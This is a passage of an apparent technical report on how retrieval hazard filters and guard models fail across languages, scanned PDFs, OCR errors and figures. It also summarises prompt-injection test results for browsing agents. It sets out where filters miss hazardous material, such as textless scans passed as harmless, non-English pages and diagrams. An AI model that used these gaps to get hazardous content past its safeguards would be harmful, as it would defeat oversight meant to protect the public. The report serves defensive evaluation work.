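It is unclear why the guard does so badly in Hindi and Thai. The company points to a shortage of harmful training examples, which make up 29% of its Indic records and 30% of its Southeast Asian ones, against 45% in English. But its own breakdown gives even lower shares for the European group (27%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), where the guard does far better. Vajjala also saw Granite Guardian flag too many harmless prompts, with an especially large imbalance in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Swahili uses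 the Latin alphabet, so script can't be the whole explanation.

Over-flagging can hide a coverage gap or eventually cause one. On the figures above, a filter that behaved like the smaller HaloGuard would catch 94% of hazardous Hindi pages, which would satisfy a developer who measured only recall. But it would also block 69% of harmless Hindi pages, so a flag would be very weak evidence that a page was hazardous. Once Hindi-speaking users complained, the developer would probably raise the threshold for Hindi pages or exempt them from the filter, and recall would fall.

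### Refusals are a separate layer

When a filter misses a hazardous page, the reader model may still decline to help with it. Developers train this behaviour into the reader model, and it can be strong in a language where the filter is weak, or the reverse. Results for one are therefore weak evidence of how well the other works in that language.

Studies usually find that models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English, particularly in low-resource languages. Joshi and colleagues sent harmful prompts to 12 openly available models and used CultureGuard to judge the answers. The worst, a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters and reasoning switched off, answered safely 97% of the time in English but 67% on average in the other eight languages, including 36% in Hindi. Larger models generally had smaller gaps. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, was almost as safe in other languages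 (96%) as in English (97%), and its successor, Gemma 3, was slightly safer in other languages (93%) than in English (91%). Any errors CultureGuard made in particular languages will have affected these figures.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found the reverse pattern on a larger scale. They sent the MultiJail prompts in ten languages to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families and collected ten answers to each prompt. Most models ran at four settings that control how varied their answers are, for a total of 61 configurations and 1.9 million answers.

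Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek ones and 2 of the 5 Claude ones. Grok answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which leaves little room for differences between languages. GPT models mostly followed the usual pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

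A model could look safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked Grok's answers for signs that it hadn't understood and found them in 2.2% of cases. Correcting for this changed the rates by less than one percentage point, and Grok still did 6 to 9 points worse in English than in each low-resource language.

The reversal also appeared on XSafety, again in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. Nobody has yet explained what causes the reversal.

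The paper also reports possible problems with some of the MultiJail prompts. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible. One translation changed hot-wiring a car to warming it. An AI model judged 45 of the 315 English originals benign or mostly harmless. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a particular prompt was to handle safely in a particular language, though the worst translations accounted for some extreme cases.

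A joint test by national AI institutes also suggests that the problem is smaller than it appeared in the early studies. It found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English for most types of harm.

None of this shows how a complete system behaves. An unsafe answer reaches the user only after every layer has let it through, so a test of the finished product can't show which of the input classifier, the model's refusals or the output classifier was at fault. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledged in July 2026 that it is unclear which layer fails.

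These refusal tests don't cover requests in one language that retrieve documents in another. Zhang and colleagues put the harmful request itself into another language, but a browsing agent can also answer an English request from a Thai page. The filter then has to classify Thai, while the reader model decides whether to refuse an English request with Thai material attached. The model's refusal training in English may be enough if the request itself looks harmful, but if the request looks innocent and only the page is hazardous, the model has to recognise the hazard in Thai.

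### From chat prompts to retrieved documents

A gap in a filter's language coverage matters only if the reader model receives pages in the missed language and can use them. Search engines largely return pages in the language of the query, so an English question usually brings up English pages. But a user who writes in Japanese will get Japanese pages without trying to avoid a filter, and an agent can translate its queries when it finds too little in English. Agents have some success working this way. BrowseComp-ZH, a 2025 benchmark, has agents answer questions by searching Chinese websites, although the systems in the original test failed most of them.

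Reader models can usually understand hazardous documents in languages other than English. When Zhang and colleagues checked how often GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, failed to understand one-line questions, they found a rate of 0.32% in Javanese and zero in the nine other languages. The rate for documents will be higher, because a technical paper is much harder to follow than a one-line question, but large reader models are also more capable than GPT-4.1 mini.

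When the reader model understands almost everything it retrieves, exposure (the share of hazardous items that the filter misses and the model can use) is close to one minus the filter's recall. If a hazard classifier had the same recall on documents as the Nemotron guard had on Aya's prompts, exposure would be about 0.19 in English and 0.72 in Arabic. With CultureGuard's recall, the Arabic figure would be 0.06.

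Documents differ from chat prompts in several ways that could make these estimates too high or too low.

Scientific writing shares more words across languages than everyday speech does. A Finnish paper on brewing will probably call the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, as an English one would, so a classifier or even an English keyword list has a term to recognise. A Finnish home-brewing guide will use "hiiva", the Finnish word for yeast. The same subject may therefore be easy to catch in a journal but hard to catch on a hobbyist's website, where the practical instructions are more likely to be.

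A translated keyword list can miss relevant pages and flag irrelevant ones. Finnish nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so "vierre" (wort) also appears as "vierrettä" and "vierteen", and a filter that looks for exact matches would miss both. "Humala" means both hops and drunkenness, so a filter that matched it would also flag many pages about drunkenness.

A classifier's training may also transfer less well across languages for rare technical words. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model that separates the difficulty of a prompt from the general effect of its language. They found that the largest language-specific gaps clustered in practical subjects such as theft, property crime and weapons, while more abstract subjects such as discrimination had smaller gaps. Their results concern refusals, but if the cause lies in how models represent physical concepts across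 languages, a classifier for practical technical instructions could have the same weakness.

A guard reads a limited number of tokens at a time. HaloGuard, for example, was trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens. A 1,000-token English page fits within that limit, but the same page takes 3,000 tokens in a language that needs three times as many, and a guard that stops at 1,200 reads only 40% of it.

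Scoring the page chunk by chunk, as O'Brien and colleagues did, avoids this cut-off, but it also affects languages unevenly, because a single flagged chunk flags the whole page. Suppose each harmless chunk has an independent 5% chance of being flagged by mistake. The English page fits in one chunk, so it has a 5% chance of a false positive. The other page needs three, so its chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The same threshold would then block nearly three times as many harmless pages in that language, even if the classifier were as accurate on each chunk as it is in English.

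But longer text may also be easier to classify. Joshi and colleagues tested the guards on chatbot answers as well as prompts, and the English-trained Nemotron guard lost less on the answers. It averaged 0.79 on answers over the nine languages, compared with 0.64 on prompts, and its Japanese score was 0.71 instead of 0.50. An answer is usually longer than a prompt and may contain more clues about its purpose. Answers are probably the nearest thing to documents in the published multilingual tests, but they are far shorter than a paper, and a language model wrote them in response to a question that often signals harm by itself.

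**Mixed languages.** Many papers in other languages have an abstract, captions or references in English, and an English-trained filter could recognise the subject from these alone. If the filter blocks the whole document when any passage scores highly, the English abstract is enough to stop a Finnish paper. If it redacts only those passages, it may remove the abstract and deliver the Finnish methods section, which contains the practical detail.

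Guards vary in how well they handle text that mixes languages. On a set of harmful prompts that switch between languages, Bansal and Mishra report F1 scores of 0.53 for DuoGuard, 0.77 for Llama Guard 3, 0.91 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 0.92 for their own guard. Astroware says that HaloGuard covers such text only partly, because every translated example in its training data is in a single language.

Translated test prompts tend to keep the structure of the English originals, which may make them easier for an English-trained classifier than text by a native writer. The evidence is mixed. Bansal and Mishra's guard did worse on naturally collected text, but Vajjala's classifiers did best on Aya Red-teaming, the only set in that study whose prompts were not translations. Hazardous documents are mostly native writing, so tests built from translated English papers could overestimate or underestimate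 how well a filter catches them.

### What developers can already do

The guard results support training on a small, varied set of languages. In NVIDIA's figures, four languages give most of the benefit of twelve, as long as the four are not all closely related. HaloGuard's early failure shows that the training data also needs harmless examples in every language. A hazard classifier therefore needs translations of ordinary biology and chemistry as well as of hazardous material. Otherwise, it may learn to treat any Chinese chemistry paper as suspect.

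A developer can also set a separate threshold for each language, because a single threshold gives a different recall and false positive rate in each one, as the Hindi and Thai results show. This requires labelled examples in each language, though far fewer than training does. For a language with no test examples, the filter should treat a low score as uninformative, since DuoGuard presumably gave low scores to nearly all the Ukrainian abuse it missed.

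A cascade can send every non-English page to its second-stage classifier, whatever the keyword list finds, but this helps only if the classifier can handle the language or the filter first translates the page into English.

### CBRN and cyber material

The published figures include almost nothing on the hazards that retrieval filters mainly exist to stop. MultiJail's categories include weapons but mostly cover harms such as theft, hate speech, fraud and self-harm. Aya Red-teaming covers bullying, discrimination, violence and similar harms, and RTP-LX, the fourth of Vajjala's test sets, covers toxic language. None of the three has a category for CBRN or hacking.

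Astroware wrote policies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for offensive cyber operations, and its training data contains examples of both in many languages. But its multilingual results combine all subjects into one score per language group. The company also limits HaloGuard to users' prompts and says it doesn't validate retrieved documents.

There is even less public evidence on how well large developers' CBRN classifiers work in languages other than English. OpenAI published results in other languages for ChatGPT agent's answers but not for its biology monitor, so people outside the company could know that the system answers well in Hindi without knowing whether its monitor works in Hindi.

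Guard results can't fill this gap by themselves. A CBRN classifier has to separate hazardous technical text from legitimate technical text on the same subject, which is a much finer distinction than separating a request for help with a burglary from a request for a recipe. A classifier that makes this distinction correctly in English may fail to make it in another language, even when it still recognises the general topic. In OpenAI's two-stage monitor, the topical classifier might therefore work in another language while the reasoning monitor misjudges the text it receives. Measuring each stage's recall on technical documents in each language would show whether this happens.

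## Scanned PDFs and page images

Whatever a document's language, a filter can judge it only if it receives the text. Many older books, technical reports and journal articles exist online only as scans. A scan may contain no text that software can extract, but a modern reader model can often read it as easily as typed text.

### How a page reaches a model

A PDF exported from a word processor stores the characters and their positions in a text layer, which a program can copy out almost instantly. A plain scan stores only a picture of each page.

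A program has to run OCR to get text from a scan. Older OCR engines find the lines of text in the picture and recognise the characters in each. Many newer ones are vision-language models that write out the transcription token by token. These usually work better on bad pages, but they can also add text that isn't on the page. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), such models occasionally fall into loops of repeated text, particularly on blank or degraded pages, and sometimes produce text from an empty page.

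A reader model that accepts images can read scanned pages without a transcription, because the browsing tool can render each page as an image and pass it to the model. For example, the research agent described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) interprets text, images and PDFs from the web.

Suppose a user asks about traditional ales and the search returns a scan of an old brewing manual. The filter reads only text layers.

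1. The filter's extraction program looks for a text layer, finds none and returns an empty string.
2. The keyword list finds no brewing terms in the empty string, so the first stage lets the document through.
3. If the filter has no first stage, the classifier scores the empty string and gives it a low score, because nothing in it resembles brewing instructions.
4. The filter releases the PDF as harmless.
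5. The browsing tool renders the twelve pages as images, and the reader model reads the recipe.

Every component worked as designed, but the filter wrongly treated a page without text as free of hazards. A safer filter would count the page as unscored and hold it back until OCR or an image classifier had examined it.

### When the text layer and the visible page disagree

Filters can easily detect a PDF with no text layer, but they can miss scanned pages when other pages in the file contain text. Some libraries add a typed cover sheet with a title and a copyright notice to a scanned article. A filter that checks only whether the PDF contains text will then not send the article itself to OCR. Counting the characters on each page would reveal the problem.

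A font can number its characters in its own way and lack the table that converts the numbers back into letters. The page then looks normal on screen, but text copied from it is gibberish. A text layer can also contain words that the visible page doesn't show.

The most common disagreement between a PDF's text layer and its page image probably comes from old OCR. An archive scans a book, runs OCR on it once and stores the result as a text layer behind the picture. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) measured the damage in such layers across 3.1 billion words of pre-1918 Polish from Internet Archive scans, using four simple checks, such as looking for a digit stuck to a letter or a capital in mid-word. The checks flagged 1.83% of the words, compared with 0.26% in a collection of clean editions, which suggests real damage of about 1.6%. Half of the documents had a flagged rate below 1.59%, a tenth had more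 than 3.30%, and the worst had 20.89%. The checks can't detect a misreading that looks like an ordinary word, so the true rates are higher.

### OCR accuracy by script, print quality and layout

A filter can avoid old text layers by running its own OCR, but that OCR then has to read each page about as well as the reader model does. OCR accuracy depends heavily on the script.

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on images of single sentences in 158 scripts. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, transcribed 95.3% of Latin-script sentences with a character error rate of at most 5%. That share was 82.7% across nine other widely used scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Thai, and 7.7% across the remaining 148. The averages for all 14 systems were 87.6%, 60.0% and 2.3%, respectively.

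Tens of millions of people use some of those 148 scripts, such as Khmer and Sinhala. Poor OCR in these scripts creates a coverage gap only if the reader model can read them better, and GPT-4.1, the other proprietary model in the test, scored only 1.6%. But GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and Flash-Lite is a small model, so a stronger reader model may already read some of these scripts. The gap is more certain in the nine widely used scripts, where GLM-OCR, a specialised OCR model, transcribed 29.8% of sentences near-perfectly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini.

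When OCR systems can't read a script, they usually output text anyway, often in another script. In Kargaran and colleagues' test, 68.4% of outputs were in the wrong script and 6.0% were blank, averaged over all the scripts. A page in Gujarati may come back as fluent-looking text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The filter then scores text that has little to do with the page, with no sign that the OCR failed.

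Such errors could also cause a filter with a separate threshold for each language to apply the wrong one, if it identifies the language from a bad transcription. *MORE* (2026) tested document parsing (recovering a page's text and structure) across 149 languages and found that systems that recognised the text badly also tended to produce output that software assigned to the wrong language.

In *MDPBench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 23 systems on whole pages in 17 languages. They printed 850 digital pages or displayed them on a screen, then photographed each one three times, varying the light and angle. The average score out of 100 was 17.8 points lower on the photographs than on the digital originals, and 14.0 points lower in non-Latin scripts than in Latin ones. The table shows five of the systems. The language scores combine digital and photographed pages.

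| System | Type | Digital pages | Photographed pages | English | Russian | Arabic | Thai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 90.4 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 85.6 | 63.0 | 79.4 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| dots.mocr | OCR specialist | 90.5 | 77.2 | 87.4 | 71.2 | 83.3 | 77.9 |
| GLM-OCR | OCR specialist | 77.9 | 63.7 | 84.5 | 64.2 | 21.7 | 27.4 |
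| PP-StructureV3 | Chain of older tools | 56.2 | 41.7 | 68.7 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 11.9 |

A filter that used GLM-OCR to read pages before they reached Gemini 3 Pro would work fairly well on English pages. It would miss most of the text on Arabic pages, which Gemini 3 Pro reads almost as well as English ones.

A small OCR model can read some scripts better than a much larger general model. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) reports an error of about 1% on Telugu for PaddleOCR-VL, which has 0.9 billion parameters, against 76% for a general model with 72 billion. These are the developers' own figures, but if they hold up, a filter using the small model would read Telugu scans that the large one can't read reliably.

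#### Worn, photographed and crooked pages

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) isolates the effect of print quality by testing 58 models on three versions of the same 1,475 generated pages. Compared with clean images, the average score out of 100 fell by 3.34 points when software simulated wear and by 11.61 points on real photographs, photocopies and compressed screenshots.

General vision-language models lost 9.30 points on the real captures, while specialist models that analyse the layout before reading each region lost 14.23. TeleOCR, a specialist, had the best score on clean pages, 87.2, but scored 69.1 on real captures. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.0 on clean pages and 75.7 on real captures. A developer who chose TeleOCR for its clean-page score would have a filter that reads bad photographs less accurately than a reader model like Gemini does.

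Different defects affect different tools. In *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), GLM-OCR scored above 90 on warped, badly lit and screen-photographed pages but 85 on pages photographed at an angle. In *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025), which compares OCR tools on clinical reports, Tesseract made more errors on blurred or unevenly lit pages, docTR on rotated pages, and Surya on pages where print showed through from the back. Small multimodal models were much less sensitive to all of these defects. Pooling engines with different weaknesses could therefore help, as it does with web-page extractors.

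#### Columns and missing lines

Text extracted from a page with several columns can come out in the wrong order. In the 58-model test, the best score for reading order was 75 out of 100, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the model with the best overall average, scored 60. Wrong order has little effect on a classifier that relies mainly on which words occur, but the classifier may miss instructions whose steps end up far apart.

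Parsers also omit text. One dropped a single label and its 25% weighting from a financial page but kept the entries around it. The output looked complete, so nothing in it would signal the omission to a filter.

### How recognition errors change a classifier's score

Classifiers that sort documents by topic tolerate misspelt text well. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018) summarises older studies of simple text classifiers, including one in which accuracy barely dropped at 40% noise. A topic usually affects many words on a page, so a classifier can still identify it when some of them are misspelt.

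Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured how text-extraction errors affect the classification of biomedical text. They trained a simple word-based classifier to sort 10,000 examples from COVID-19 papers into prevention, treatment and epidemiology, then added artificial errors resembling those of OCR. The errors lowered F1, averaged over the three topics, from 0.773 to 0.765, and a cautious spelling corrector recovered about four-fifths of the loss. They also tested BioBERT, a neural model trained on biomedical text, on 103 real abstracts with extraction errors, and correcting the text first made almost no difference to its results.

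These results are reassuring about broad topics, but they probably understate the effect on a hazard filter, whose finer distinction between hazardous and legitimate biology may depend on fewer words. The artificial errors were also lenient on technical terms. In Hassan and colleagues' formula, the chance of damage falls with the length of the word, from 7.5% for four letters to 3.75% for sixteen. If OCR instead misreads characters at random, long words suffer most:

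chance that a word survives = (1 − character error rate)^(number of letters)

Most systems in *GlotOCR Bench* had a character error rate of at least 2% on Latin script. At 2%, a system reads "wort" correctly 92% of the time, but "saccharification", the conversion of starch into sugar during brewing, only 72% of the time.

OCR errors affect keyword lists more than classifiers, because specialised terms are mostly long and longer words are more likely to be misread. Under the rule in *Deep Ignorance*, a document needs two listed terms to reach the classifier. A page containing only two, each sixteen letters long and used once, would fall short 48% of the time. A page with ten listed terms would almost always reach the classifier. Ordinary OCR errors therefore mostly make the filter miss pages that barely meet the two-term threshold. If the OCR can't read a scan's script at all, the list finds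 nothing.

Unusual text can also cause false positives. In *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), an existing classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless Bible passages, possibly because of their archaic language. Old scans combine archaic language with OCR damage, so a developer should measure the false positive rate on them separately.

### Guard models that have to read a picture

A filter can also give the page image to a guard model that accepts pictures. A guard can only catch what it receives in a form it can read, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes this limit as fixed at deployment. A text-only guard therefore can't check the picture, and improving the reader model doesn't change that.

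Guards that accept images have mostly learned from photographs. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a training set from a pool of more than 200 million real photographs and from pictures made by seven image generators. They kept the images that best matched more than 8,480 short descriptions of people, actions and settings. A page of dense print would rarely match such a description, so the set probably contains few such pages.

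The one direct test of text inside images is small. *KidsNanny* uses 44 images from the sexual-content part of a public test set, chosen because their words mattered more than the picture. Its developers judged 25 of them unsafe.

| System | How it reads the words | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlavaGuard | From the image | 14 of 25 | Not calculated here |
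| ShieldGemma 2 | From the image | 21 of 25 | About 14 of 19 |
| KidsNanny | OCR, then a text model | 25 of 25 | 8 of 19 |

The last column is calculated from the published recall and precision. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 84% of the unsafe images but also about 74% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Its developers had already excluded images that are unsafe only because of the text in them. KidsNanny did better by extracting the text first, although the company tested its own product. Results on 44 images of one kind of harm also can't show how well any of these systems would handle a technical page.

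Scanned documents appear in guard tests mainly as harmless examples. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard with about 4 billion parameters that judges text and images together. Its training data included harmless documents, charts and diagrams, added to stop it from flagging professional material. The guard flagged 3.0% of the images in three harmless test sets. Most of these false positives were forms and scanned pages, possibly because they resemble private papers. The tests contained no hazardous documents, so they don't measure how many hazardous scans the guard would catch.

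A general guard would also need instructions about the particular hazard. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Ant Group that lets developers supply rules in plain language, such as a rule against brewing instructions. When the team changed the rules at test time, the guard's accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for a general model. The paper's benchmark includes harmful requests written inside pictures, but these are requests to a chatbot and are far shorter than a page of a manual.

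### Prompt injection in text and visual browsers

OpenAI's prompt-injection tests compare text and images more directly, although they measure a different skill. The tests checked whether ChatGPT agent would ignore irrelevant instructions and data-extraction attempts planted on web pages. The agent ignored them in 99.5% of cases in its text-based browser and 95% in its visual browser, where it works from what appears on the screen.

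OpenAI generated the text cases synthetically but based the visual ones on scenarios that red teamers had found, which are likely to be harder. This could account for some or all of the difference in results.

The earlier tests of OpenAI's research agent offer a closer comparison, because they used the same five kinds of attack with and without images. Before OpenAI added its defences, attacks succeeded in 30 of 986 text-only cases (3%) and 18 of 161 cases with images (11%). Afterwards, one attack succeeded in each group, out of 985 text-only cases and 181 with images. The groups with images are small, but the model seems to have been more vulnerable to attacks with images at first, and the defences removed most of the difference.

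Resisting prompt injection is a different task from detecting hazards, so OpenAI's results don't measure how many hazardous scans a filter would miss. They are still a reason for developers to test images separately instead of assuming that results on text carry over.

### Scoring the pages that the reader model receives

The main remedy is again to give the reader model exactly what the classifier scored. For a PDF, the filter opens the file once, renders every page as an image and scores those images, either directly or after OCR. It then delivers only those same images. If the reader model also needs the text layer, the filter scores that too and acts on the higher score. A large mismatch between the text layer and the OCR output is reason enough to send the page for a closer check.

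This works only if the reader model can't get another version of a page. An agent that can run code might open the original PDF and enlarge a page, so the filter has to hold back the file until it has scored every page. The classifier also has to see each page at the same resolution as the reader model. If the classifier shrinks a page more, small print in a footnote may be legible only to the reader model.

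A filter that relies on OCR must also detect when the OCR has failed. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes OCRerrcr, a small model that marks likely errors in a text without a correct version for comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes discarding a document if the average confidence of its transcription is below 0.8. That suits training data, where losing a document matters little. In a hazard filter for retrieval, an average over the whole document could hide a few badly transcribed pages that contain the hazardous content. If 38 pages of a 40-page scan have a confidence of 0.95 and two have 0.20, the average is 0.91 and the document passes. The filter should therefore check confidence page by page, and withhold low-confidence pages or send them to a classifier that works on images.

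Long documents are a problem for guards that read images. The Nemotron guard accepts one image at a time, and Singh and colleagues list multi-page documents as out of scope. A developer can run such a guard on each page separately, but the false positives add up, as they do when a filter scores text in chunks. If each page independently has a 3% chance of a false positive, a harmless 40-page scan has a 70% chance of at least one flag.

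Blocking a whole document whenever one page is flagged would make most long scans unavailable, while withholding only the flagged pages would remove about one page in 40.

Page-by-page scoring can also miss a hazard that no single page reveals. A brewing manual might list ingredients on one page and give the temperatures and times on the next, and neither page alone would look much like a recipe. The filter could score each pair of neighbouring pages together, but this roughly doubles the number of images it processes and would still miss a procedure whose parts are ten pages apart. Running OCR on the whole scan and scoring long stretches of the transcript would cover that case, if the OCR can read the pages.

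## Figures, diagrams and laboratory photographs

OCR can recover the words on a scanned page, but technical documents also put information into pictures with few or no words. A text filter typically receives only the caption of such a picture, while a reader model that accepts images receives the picture itself.

### What the caption leaves out

Suppose a brewing manual has a flow diagram captioned "Overview of the process". A row of boxes shows milling, mashing, straining, boiling, cooling and fermenting, each labelled with its temperature and time. One arrow runs back from straining to mashing, because the brewer pours the first cloudy liquid back over the grain. Another arrow, labelled "hops", enters the boiling box at three different times.

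Someone could learn most of how to brew beer from that diagram, but the caption contains no steps or quantities. OCR would lose the arrows, which show the order of the steps and the return of the liquid to the grain. A classifier might still recognise the subject from the labels, but it would have much less information if the diagram used symbols for the vessels and numbers that refer to a key on another page.

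Some pictures have no text to recover. Two arrows on a drawing of a wort chiller can show that the cooling water flows opposite to the wort. To check whether the starch in the grain has turned to sugar, brewers add iodine to a drop of the liquid, which turns blue-black if starch remains. A photograph of a blue-black drop next to an amber one lets a beginner judge the result at a glance.

### What vision-language models can read

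The best-known evidence on laboratory images comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about troubleshooting experiments. In April 2026, SecureBio ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 322 questions. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only some of the questions.

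The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the experts' average score as 21.1%, but only on the questions that need no image. It counts 279 questions in the whole test, 172 of which need an image. On that count, a model that answered every text-only question correctly and every image question wrongly would score 38%. GPT-5.5 must therefore have got at least 22% of the image questions right, and probably far more, since it is unlikely to have answered every text-only question correctly. If the 43 questions that only SecureBio counts were all text-only, the minimum would fall to 10%.

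Large developers treat this ability as relevant to weapons risk. OpenAI lists "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" among the biological and chemical evaluations for GPT-5.5 Instant, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test.

However, a correct answer to a question about an image doesn't prove that the model used the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions about images of diseased tissue, with and without the images. Guessing would give 25%, but one commercial model averaged 50.0% without the images. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, did benefit from the images, averaging 52.7% with them and 34.7% without.

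*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes a set of 80 X-rays that all show the finding in question, so a system that always answered "yes" would score 100%. One vision-language model did score 100%. A control system that received only text scored 84%, and the majority answer of three human readers scored 76%.

Some of GPT-5.5's virology score could likewise come from clues in the questions. SecureBio's question-and-answer tests make guessing harder because the model has to select every correct option or write its own answer. But a model with enough background knowledge might still work out an answer without the picture.

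Models do worse on *VIALS* (2026), which tests how well they interpret life-science images when given only the images and a question. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5% over three runs and answered fewer than 17% of the questions correctly in all three. If every answer had an independent 26.5% chance of being right, all three answers to a question would be right only about 2% of the time. If the actual rate is near 17%, the models read a minority of the images quite reliably and usually fail on the rest.

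These scores affect the size of the coverage gap. If a filter catches no hazardous figures and the reader model can use 26.5% of them, as a rough guess, exposure is 1 × 0.265, or about 0.27, compared with 0.05 for English prose in the earlier example. The guess could easily be too low for labelled flow diagrams, which should be easier to read than an unlabelled laboratory image. It could be too high for photographs that take years of experience to interpret.

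### What image guards learn to look for

Image guards mostly learn to recognise things a content moderator would remove from a website, such as nudity, violence, visible weapons and hateful memes. A brewing diagram contains none of these, and neither would most diagrams of a hazardous process, which would look like illustrations from a chemistry textbook.

The guards' written policies go further. *SingGuard* has a category for weapons of mass destruction, and *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has one for biological, chemical and radioactive materials. A guard could learn from such a category to flag a photograph of a drum with a warning symbol, but whether it would also flag a line drawing of pipes depends on its training examples.

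Two of the steps Wang and colleagues used to choose their images could remove technical figures. They discarded images that were too bright, which may include black line drawings on a white page. They also had two models label each image and kept only those on which the models agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but two models are likely to disagree about a dual-use diagram.

NVIDIA's Nemotron guard was trained on harmless diagrams. A guard that sees harmless diagrams but no hazardous ones in training could wrongly learn that diagrams are harmless in general, the reverse of HaloGuard's early mistake with Chinese.

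A developer could instead use a guard that accepts new rules and add a rule for the particular hazard. *SingGuard* tested this on 500 examples that were harmless under the default policy but broke a rule added for the test. The guard's slowest and most careful mode caught 57% of them, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. Even with a suitable rule, SingGuard would therefore miss many items that its default policy treats as harmless.

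### Scores on images alone

*SingGuard* also compares guards on six sets of images with no accompanying text. This is fairly close to the task of a filter that receives a figure from a web page, since there is no user request to suggest the figure's purpose. The table shows F1 for five of the guards.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 | GuardReasoner-VL | GPT-5.1 | SingGuard-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
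| Mixed unsafe images | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Nudity | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hateful memes | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Weapons | 0.0025 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Crime scenes | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Violence | 0.1875 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision's score of 0.0025 on weapons means that it caught about one weapon image in 800, unless nearly everything it flagged was wrong. Its score on violence implies that it caught 10% to 12% of violent images, if at least half of its flags were right. It can process images, since it scored 0.83 on nudity, but its developers built it for conversations about images, and here it had to judge images alone. Llama Guard 4 does better but still scores below 0.7 on five of the six sets.

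Ant Group made both SingGuard and this comparison, and SingGuard's training data included weapons, crime scenes and violence. Still, GuardReasoner-VL and GPT-5.1 scored high on weapons, which shows that a model can learn to spot a visible gun.

F1 scores on small test sets like these don't show how many harmless pictures a guard would block in use. Ant Group's larger benchmark gives a better idea, with 10,697 harmful images and 29,966 that are sensitive but harmless, such as medical or educational pictures. LLaVAShield caught 99% of the harmful images, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 68% of the harmless ones. A filter with that error rate would make most illustrated medical articles unusable. SingGuard-8B caught 96% of the harmful images and flagged about 15% of the harmless ones, while Llama Guard 4 caught 53% and flagged about 8%.

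Yu and colleagues compared guards' F1 scores on users' prompts that were text, text with images, or images alone. Each text score is an average over seven test sets, and each of the others comes from one set.

| System | Text | Text with image | Image alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
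| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| ProGuard-7B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

Every system does worse on images than on text, so the image set may be harder. ProGuard-7B scored 0.16 lower on images than on text, even though its training data contained almost equal amounts of text, images, and text with images. Llama Guard 4's drop was about twice as large. Yu and colleagues attribute earlier guards' bias towards text to a scarcity of images in their training data, and ProGuard's better results fit that explanation.

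Naming the type of harm was even harder. Llama Guard 4 chose the right category for 23% of harmful texts, 7% of harmful text-image pairs and 5% of harmful images. Yu and colleagues defined the categories themselves, which favours ProGuard, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such advantage and its accuracy also fell, from 71% on text to 31% on images. This matters for a retrieval hazard filter, which has to pick out one kind of hazard and let other sensitive pictures through.

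None of the six image sets in *SingGuard* consists of hazardous technical figures. Wang and colleagues compare their dataset with eight earlier ones, and nothing in the comparison suggests that any of those tests such figures either. Ant Group's large benchmark follows a policy that covers weapons of mass destruction, but its image scores combine all categories. OpenAI's image tests of GPT-6 Astra grade the model's response, not a filter's classification of the picture.

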